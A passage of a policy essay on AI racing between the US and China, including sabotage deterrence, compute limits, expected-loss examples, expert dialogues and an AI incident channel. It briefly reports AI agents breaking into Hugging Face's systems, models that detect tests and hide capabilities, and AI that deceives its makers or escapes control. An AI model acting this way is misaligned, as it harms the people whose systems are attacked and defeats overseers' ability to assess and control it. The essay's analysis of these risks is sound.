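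Sabotage might also fail. MIRI points out that developers can resume work from a saved copy of a model. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that sabotage could become a routine setback in the race.

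The threat of sabotage may not be believable, either. Wildeford and Delaney recall in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged.

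#### The replies

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. A state that insisted on racing would at least have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

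Their best reply is that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race itself. Frightened governments might sabotage each other even if nobody had written about MAIM, and an agreed ladder of responses could be safer than improvisation. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this some support. In its simplest model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. But both would do better by cooperating, so in that model they need a way out of sabotage.

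Hendrycks and Khoja also complain that critics judge MAIM by the conditions for nuclear retaliation, although it relies on preemption. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers some of the technical objections, but it gives up the most valuable part of the nuclear idea, because MAIM requires each side to be able and willing to strike first. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike.

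MAIM resembles the ABM Treaty in one way. The treaty left cities open to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But destroying a city would have left the enemy's missiles intact, so neither side gained by attacking cities first, whereas destroying a data centre removes the threat. The reason to destroy it grows as the rival gets closer to superintelligence, and a state that expects an attack then has a reason to hide its work or hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

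### Protecting AI projects from attack

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would disperse, conceal and harden its own. Both would watch for accidents and misuse, prepare their societies for AI-driven attacks, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also borrow the idea of resilience from the Cold War. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

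These plans seem closer to Wohlstetter's advice than MAIM does. A state can start on its own, and if it could survive an attack, it would have less need to act in a hurry. But unlike a protected missile, a protected AI project can become more dangerous over time, because it can go on to win the race or escape control, which is what the rival fears.

Mazarr answers that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither government will face sudden defeat. He accepts that this could change if a single decisive threshold appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja think a sudden leap is plausible, and would see heavy fortification as a sign that a rival was preparing for one. Experts who all want stability therefore disagree about whether to protect data centres, a disagreement the arms controllers did not have about missiles.

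Concealment would also make agreements harder to check, which was the Americans' objection to mobile missiles in 1967.

### Verified limits on computing power

MIRI would draw the red line much earlier than automated research, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would delay some of AI's benefits, but other states could see the limit more easily because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Among the works Hatz reviewed, a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

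A chip is harder to find than uranium, however, because it gives off no radiation, and limits on hardware do little once somebody has released a trained model for others to copy. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system is dangerous, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that research on the inner workings of AI models is not yet mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

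Inspectors might be able to count chips and estimate how heavily the chips were being used. That would be enough for a crude limit on the largest projects, though better algorithms would gradually let developers do more within that limit.

### When a small change in the estimate reverses the advice

The danger of racing depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a rival is already racing to build superintelligence, and that for the other state, losing the race would be a harm of 40 units and a catastrophe a harm of 100. If that state holds back, it will lose the race and still face a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from the rival's project, so its expected harm is 40 plus 10, or 50.

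If the state races too, it halves its chance of losing, which reduces the expected harm of losing to 20. But two hurried projects are more dangerous than one. If the chance of catastrophe rises to 25 per cent, the total expected harm from racing is 20 plus 25, or 45, and the state should race. If it rises to 35 per cent, the total is 55, and the state should hold back.

The advice changes at 30 per cent, so two experts who agreed about everything else could still tell their governments to do opposite things if one put the risk at 25 per cent and the other at 35. AI safety researchers' estimates differ by far more than ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, so the example is close to what some experts expect of real governments.

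The example is simplified. It has two states that decide once, and it treats AI companies as if governments directed them. It also counts the harm of losing the race even when a catastrophe follows. Without that double counting, the expected loss is 46 from holding back and 40 or 48 from racing, so the two experts' estimates still lead to opposite advice. The value placed on catastrophe matters more. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss is 140 from holding back and 270 or 370 from racing, so both experts would hold back. The advice would then change at a risk of 12 per cent, and people who put the risk at 11 and 13 per cent would get opposite advice.

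Published models have similar turning points. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a cautious pace and a faster one. Suppose winning is worth 100 more than coming second, and racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, so that the extra speed is worth 30. If the expected loss from the added danger is 25, both countries race. If it is 35, each will stay cautious as long as the other does. The model assumes that one racing country is enough to create all the added danger, so a country whose rival is racing always does best to race too.

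*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if a state races and varies how bad the catastrophe would be. When the catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When it is less bad, the leader may pause while the state behind tries to overtake it, and two evenly matched states are the most likely to race. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model also shows when a ban would fail.

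The nuclear experts' disagreements over numbers did less damage. An expert who thought 100 surviving missiles would deter an attack and one who thought it would take 500 could both recommend silos and submarines. They would disagree about how many to build, but they wouldn't give the government opposite advice.

#### If the rival will stop too

The estimate matters less if the rival is also willing to halt. The table shows the state's expected losses, assuming that a joint halt prevents both defeat and catastrophe, and that a state racing alone is sure to win but faces a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

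| The state's choice | Rival races | Rival halts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 0 |
| Race, with a 25% risk if both race | 45 | 10 |
| Race, with a 35% risk if both race | 55 | 10 |

If the rival halts, both experts would advise the state to halt too. They disagree only about what to do if the rival races.

Winning might be worth something in itself, though. If it is worth 40, a state that cheats unnoticed ends up 30 better off. But if its rival notices immediately and resumes racing, each has an even chance of winning, and cheating leaves the state 25 or 35 worse off. The state then does better to keep to the halt, whichever expert is right.

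Experts who disagree about the risk could therefore still support a verified halt, just as those who disagreed about the number of missiles still supported protecting them. But a halt needs the rival's cooperation from the start, whereas a country could build missile silos on its own. Cheating also becomes more tempting as AGI gets closer. In a version of their model with repeated decisions, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because a state that breaks the agreement faces the consequences for longer. The United States and the Soviet Union could resume negotiations after a bad year, but an AI race might end before the two sides could meet again.

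### Measures worth having at either estimate

Some measures are useful whether the risk is 25 per cent or 35. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, look for "no-regret steps" that could be the foundations of a wider American strategy. A channel for reporting AI incidents is a good candidate. If AI agents from one country attacked another's networks without orders, the first government would need to quickly convince the second that it had not ordered the attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect such attacks to be very hard to attribute, which makes a channel more valuable. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel would cost little and would not require any country to give up weapons.

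Fujimoto and Benz make a related case for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. They suspect it may be too early for formal arms control because governments are still working out what they want from AI.

Monitoring is less obviously safe. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Armstrong and others in which competitors who know too much about each other's progress cut corners on safety. A state that discovers it is only slightly behind may rush to catch up. Kistiakowsky similarly concluded in 1958 that inspecting missiles made sense only alongside arms limits. Monitoring therefore makes more sense when states have agreed to a joint halt than while they are still racing.

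An incident channel can win wide support because it doesn't address whether to race. Second-strike stability went further because it implied which weapons governments should buy and which they should avoid.

### What the nuclear analogy is still good for

Hatz's review lists reasons to be careful with the analogy. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it can change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. Software is also harder to monitor than warheads, and experts disagree more about the danger of AI than about that of nuclear weapons.

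Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts for describing rivalry, including where AI differs, and warnings about policies that have failed before, and because it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection of works probably favours this conclusion, since she left out those that discuss the analogy without examining nuclear history closely or recommending anything for AI. But she is right that an analogy can be informative where it fails. For instance, comparing missile silos with data centres shows why protecting silos might stabilise the nuclear rivalry while protecting data centres might intensify the one over AI.

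In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means. Amodei hopes to negotiate with China while keeping the American lead. Chinese leaders could object to that, much as Soviet premier Kosygin objected in 1967 to limits that would have left the Soviet Union behind.

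The philosopher Toby Ord draws another warning from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies obtained important secrets despite the project's strict security. Ord concludes that an AI project should not put off safety work until just before it succeeds, because its ideas would leak and its rivals would be so close behind that little time would remain for that work.

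## How AI safety researchers reach governments, and who pays them

The arms controllers became influential largely because presidents and defence secretaries hired them. Wiesner advised Kennedy from the White House, and McNaughton, whom Schelling had taught, ran a Pentagon office. AI safety researchers have contacts in more countries than the arms controllers had, but few work as closely with senior officials, and many depend on the companies whose systems they evaluate.

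### Where the researchers work

More than 100 people contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda whose lead writers included Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann. Some work for government AI institutes in Britain, South Korea and Japan, or for the European Union's AI Office. Others work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, at universities, or at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety. Officials from Singapore and India also contributed, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the American government.

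In 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. His job was the nearest American equivalent to the government jobs that arms controllers held. The institute was part of a standards agency and could not tell companies what to build, much as the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had no say over the number of American missiles. A year later the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

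Researchers reach legislators mostly through nonprofits. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic risks from large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed a narrower law the following year.

Other researchers sit on international panels. Yoshua Bengio co-chaired a United Nations scientific panel on AI and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries back, according to Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such panels resemble the ozone assessments because they give every government the same findings in public. Unlike a panel, a president's science adviser could tell the president privately that a particular plan would fail.

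Researchers also make public appeals. In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican. Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that they called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. They also opposed letting AI fully automate its own improvement unless people could monitor and halt it.

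### From an expert dialogue to two presidents

The best-documented case of experts' ideas reaching policy concerns AI and nuclear weapons. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security.

- **October 2019.** The two teams held their first round. They soon found that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms.
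- **November 2023.** President Biden and President Xi endorsed official talks on AI.
- **April 2024.** Brookings reported in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) on five years of quiet meetings. The teams had agreed that people, and not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2024.** The two governments held their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva. It produced no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).
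- **August 2024.** The experts published a joint glossary of AI terms.
- **November 2024.** Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Biden, so he knew the officials who would have to act. At the 2025 Brookings event *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, he said the team was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle that people should control nuclear weapons, but he did not say that they had taken it from the experts. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and traced the agreement to the glossary. That is hard to believe, since the presidents did not need a glossary to agree on this principle.

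The American government had also promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts therefore cannot have given Washington the idea. They may have shown each government that the other would accept it, but the official talks in Geneva could have done that too. The two presidents' declaration was easy to make because neither wanted a machine to launch his missiles, and neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. A later Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, points out that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

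Most of these experts worked on military AI, so they are AI safety researchers only in a loose sense. One of the founders, Chris Meserole, has since moved closer to AI safety and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation that leading AI companies set up.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a separate series of meetings in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. The table's sources are IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* and, for the London meeting, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

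| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself on its own, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body of safety authorities, evidence from developers that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines, and independent research funds |
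| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that others can verify, and AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing signatories wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments during the Cold War had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, compared the series of meetings to the Pugwash conferences. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both brought together eminent scientists from rival countries outside official channels. But when Doty took his American colleagues to Moscow in 1967, the two groups argued in private about what drove the arms race. The AI scientists publish the points everyone will sign, so their statements reveal little about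 where the Chinese and Western participants disagreed.

The Venice signatories made more ambitious requests than those in most expert statements. They wanted the independent research funds to grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. Yet in their recommendations they avoided the questions that most divide the two governments, such as American controls on chip exports and what one country should do if the other races ahead.

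After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and the organisers report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". But officials can be enthusiastic to visiting prizewinners without changing policy, and the organisers had good reason to report a warm welcome.

By 2026 the participants were concentrating on a danger that governments could more easily agree on. In London they warned that within a year people with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had previously had. A month later the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that planned talks with China would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent may have reached this position without the scientists' advice, because new AI models had become much better at finding security flaws that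 spring and officials could see this for themselves.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together AI experts to agree on research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website. They divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

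The experts met again in May 2026 and added a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. They drew up ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent and that each agent should have only the permissions it needs. They also put new emphasis on models that can detect tests and may then hide their capabilities.

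Casper and Mindermann call the result "not a policy document". It does not say whether anyone should build superintelligence, how fast companies should go or which country should lead. Leaving those questions out allowed an unusual range of people to contribute, including staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Hendrycks and two Anthropic employees also contributed, four months before Hendrycks's organisation published its statement against Anthropic.

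AI safety researchers can agree on which experiments to run while disagreeing about what companies should do. Joint reports helped ozone scientists in a similar way, but those reports estimated damage that a treaty could limit. A government would have to do less to act on a list of research topics, and nearly everyone who wrote the list would benefit from more research funding.

Singapore's officials organised both meetings and helped write the 2026 report, so they evidently find the exercise useful. The report includes a guide for policymakers that sorts the research by problems they already face, such as cyberattacks and child safety. There is little public evidence so far that the US or Chinese government has changed a policy because of the exercise.

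### Chinese experts and the state

Some Chinese AI experts have had better access to their country's leaders than most American AI safety researchers have had to theirs. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, Zheng warned three months later that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly about that danger before, and no public record shows whether he raised it with the Politburo.

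Governments sometimes hear from foreign scientists too. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a Politburo member. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development. The official accounts do not specify which risks the two men discussed.

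The same year, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. An official from the state planning agency confirmed that the government supported it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government mainly wanted a part in global discussions, and that Chinese leaders cared more in the short run about using AI to stimulate growth. If so, the association's experts may find it easier to represent China abroad than to restrain Chinese companies.

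Chinese scholars who write about relations with the United States are the closest match to Arbatov and his colleagues in Moscow. They work at places such as Tsinghua, Fudan University and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* notes that their views are not official policy but help shape the debate in China. In May 2026 CICIR scholars cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI risks were growing. Soviet scholars had similarly quoted American scientists who opposed missile defence. In both cases the quotations are better evidence of what an author could safely publish than of what the leaders believed.

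Unlike the Soviet experts, some of the Chinese experts run or work for companies. The chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research both signed the Beijing red lines. The Chinese experts can also discuss their systems much more openly. Soviet scientists would not say in 1967 how many missiles their country planned to build, whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a report in 2025 on tests of 18 leading models for dangerous abilities.

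Chinese experts are wary of American terms, as the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin was in 1967. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had drawn up alone. The Chinese and American governments also classify the problem differently. The head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department co-chaired AI talks with Britain, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, James Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, answered, "The short answer is no."

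### The American and Chinese contacts of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, which had lapsed after the Geneva meeting two years earlier. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Relations were poor at the time. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies that month of copying American models by collecting their answers.

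Trump's public remarks did not fit easily with these talks. On the 24th, before a meeting with Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). The next day the White House said the two countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this and said the next exchange would be in November, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

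Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. Later that month, Brookings advertised an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two governments were taking the dialogue and the channel forward.

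#### Did experts suggest the channel?

Experts had asked for something like it. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit to China began, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow measures, including communication about AI incidents. The scientists at Venice had proposed incident reporting in 2024. Xiao returned to the subject on 3 September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), less than three weeks before Bessent's announcement.

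But the proposal came from the American side, and Bessent did not say where he got it. Amodei's speech asking the UN Security Council for a global alert system cannot have been the source, because he gave it on 23 September, three days after Bessent spoke. The idea was also fairly obvious by then, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Similarly, several people had called for the 1963 hotline before the Cuban missile crisis made the need for it clear.

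The link to experts is a little stronger for what Bessent said in Shenzhen. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by 2024 that weapons using AI should operate under human oversight, and by June 2026 they had met 14 times, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Officials who wanted a modest principle that both sides could accept would have found one in the experts' work. To show that they used it, a historian would need briefing papers or interviews like those Adler collected for the hotline.

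The channel may not achieve much. Some doubt that anyone will answer in an emergency. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But Sun Chenghao, also at the Tsinghua centre, thinks the channel can work without trust, because each country only has to admit that it is vulnerable.

### Who pays the researchers

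Many arms controllers earned money from defence contractors. AI safety researchers often have closer ties to the business they assess, since they may work full-time for an AI company and own shares in it. By signing the Venice and Shanghai statements, Sam Bowman of Anthropic asked governments to require safety checks of companies like his employer. Such checks might raise Anthropic's costs but hurt smaller competitors more. Similarly, Roytburg (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet rules based on the testing and verification that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended to the Security Council.

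People who work for nonprofits can still have ties to AI companies. Hendrycks signed the Shanghai statement in 2025 and was listed as director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. xAI competes with Anthropic, which his centre later attacked. xAI and Scale AI each paid him only a symbolic salary, so money is a poor explanation for his views. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, which has received money from the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, has been more independent of AI companies.

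#### Matias's comparison

In 2026 Nate Matias, who studies the social effects of technology, applied Wilson's argument about the arms controllers to AI in an essay that shares the title of Wilson's book, *Strange Stability*. He thinks industry insiders may be able to define "safety" and "alignment" to suit themselves, as they could with "stability". He also finds familiar the claim that only more research on a dangerous technology can protect people from it, and he wonders whether well-funded experts who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to recreate the military-industrial complex and its secure jobs.

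Some of the evidence fits Wilson's criticism. The Venice scientists asked for a very large research budget, and the contributors to the Singapore Consensus found it easiest to agree that their own field deserved more investment. Even the July appeal for tools to slow AI was partly a request for research funding. Amodei's case for staying at the frontier also resembles the position Wilson criticises, because it allows the most dangerous research to continue as long as careful people do it.

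Self-interest explains other behaviour less well. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn about the company's work, and Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Investors were unlikely to welcome either statement. Matias admits that his own side has a financial interest. He wants governments, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms to employ people to check AI systems, as they do for medicines and cars, and he describes every scientific dispute about AI as "a fight over who will get money and influence". If everyone has such an interest, a researcher's funding is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it does not establish who is right.

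#### What insiders know

The usual reply to critics like Matias is that insiders know things outsiders cannot. Wiesner and York could criticise missile defence effectively because they had seen the secret evidence. Gardels similarly argues that only "disinterested scientists" who know AI from the inside can restrain the companies and governments rushing ahead. But it is hard for scientists to be both independent and well informed when the companies control access to their newest models.

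Inside knowledge is valuable. Casper and Mindermann report that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety oversight. A university researcher who can use only the finished product has no good way to check whether that oversight works.

But outsiders sometimes learn things that insiders miss. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an openly available Chinese model instead. Hugging Face benefits when people share models openly, so Delangue too had an interest in telling the story, but it was a useful finding about how safeguards work in an emergency.

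CFC manufacturers paid for some of the British research on Antarctic ozone, and this did little harm because other scientists could measure the same air. If independent researchers had comparable access to unreleased AI models, it would matter much less who paid the safety researchers inside AI companies.

### Companies, not states, build the systems

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. Fujimoto and Benz take this point from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, and add that companies may give too little weight to national interests. This difference also changes whom an expert has to persuade. The American government owned its missiles, so once McNamara changed his mind about city defences, the official responsible for building those defences was on the arms controllers' side. A president who accepts an AI safety researcher's advice still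 has to get companies to follow it, through laws, contracts or pressure.

Researchers inside a company can sometimes act without a president's approval. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model without a government order. But a company's managers can reverse such a decision just as quickly, especially if competitors do not slow down too.

Company executives now also act somewhat like diplomats. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. The president of Boeing, which built the Minuteman missile, would have been very unlikely to make a comparable promise to the UN in 1967.

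The incident channel will have to work within this arrangement. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network, the White House might know no more than Beijing until the company explained what had happened. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers the channel a sensible first step but doubts that it will reduce competition between companies. Lim and Kok say the plan still lacks a key element, private-sector involvement.
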